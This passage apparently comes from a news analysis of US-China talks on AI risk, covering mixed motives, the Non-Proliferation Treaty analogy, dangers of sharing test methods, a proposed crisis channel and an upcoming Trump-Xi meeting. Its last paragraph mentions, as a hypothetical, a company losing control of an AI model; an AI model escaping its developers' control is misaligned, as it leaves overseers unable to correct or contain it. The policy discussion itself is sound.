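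The same suspicion applies to Beijing. China is behind in chips, so it gains most from rules that slow the United States, and Xi's appeals for cooperation look good to other governments when Trump rejects global regulation. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington saw as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains. On this view, the talks let both sides publicly claim to be responsible while they keep building the same weapons.

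An agreement can be useful even if the motives behind it are mixed, and the evidence that they are mixed is strong. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the superpowers' advantage and still slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Jia Min also describes a change that makes limited agreements easier. Beijing used to avoid calling the relationship competitive, but in May Xi and Trump adopted a formula that accepts competition "within proper limits". Because both governments now admit they are competing, they can discuss which actions are unacceptable without having to claim to be friends.

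A more serious objection is that talks could do harm. If each side broke its own promise about human control but believed the other's, both might take risks they would otherwise avoid. Exchanging test methods could also show a rival how to find dangerous abilities in its own models. These are good reasons to begin with measures that need little trust, such as Qi's channel, because a government that receives a call can still put its forces on alert while it checks the facts.

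The Fudan center calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. They are easy to observe, but a government can sincerely want to prevent accidents and still refuse to sell its rival advanced processors. A better test would be whether a government uses the new channel to report something that embarrasses it, such as one of its companies losing control of a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least announce who will staff the channel.
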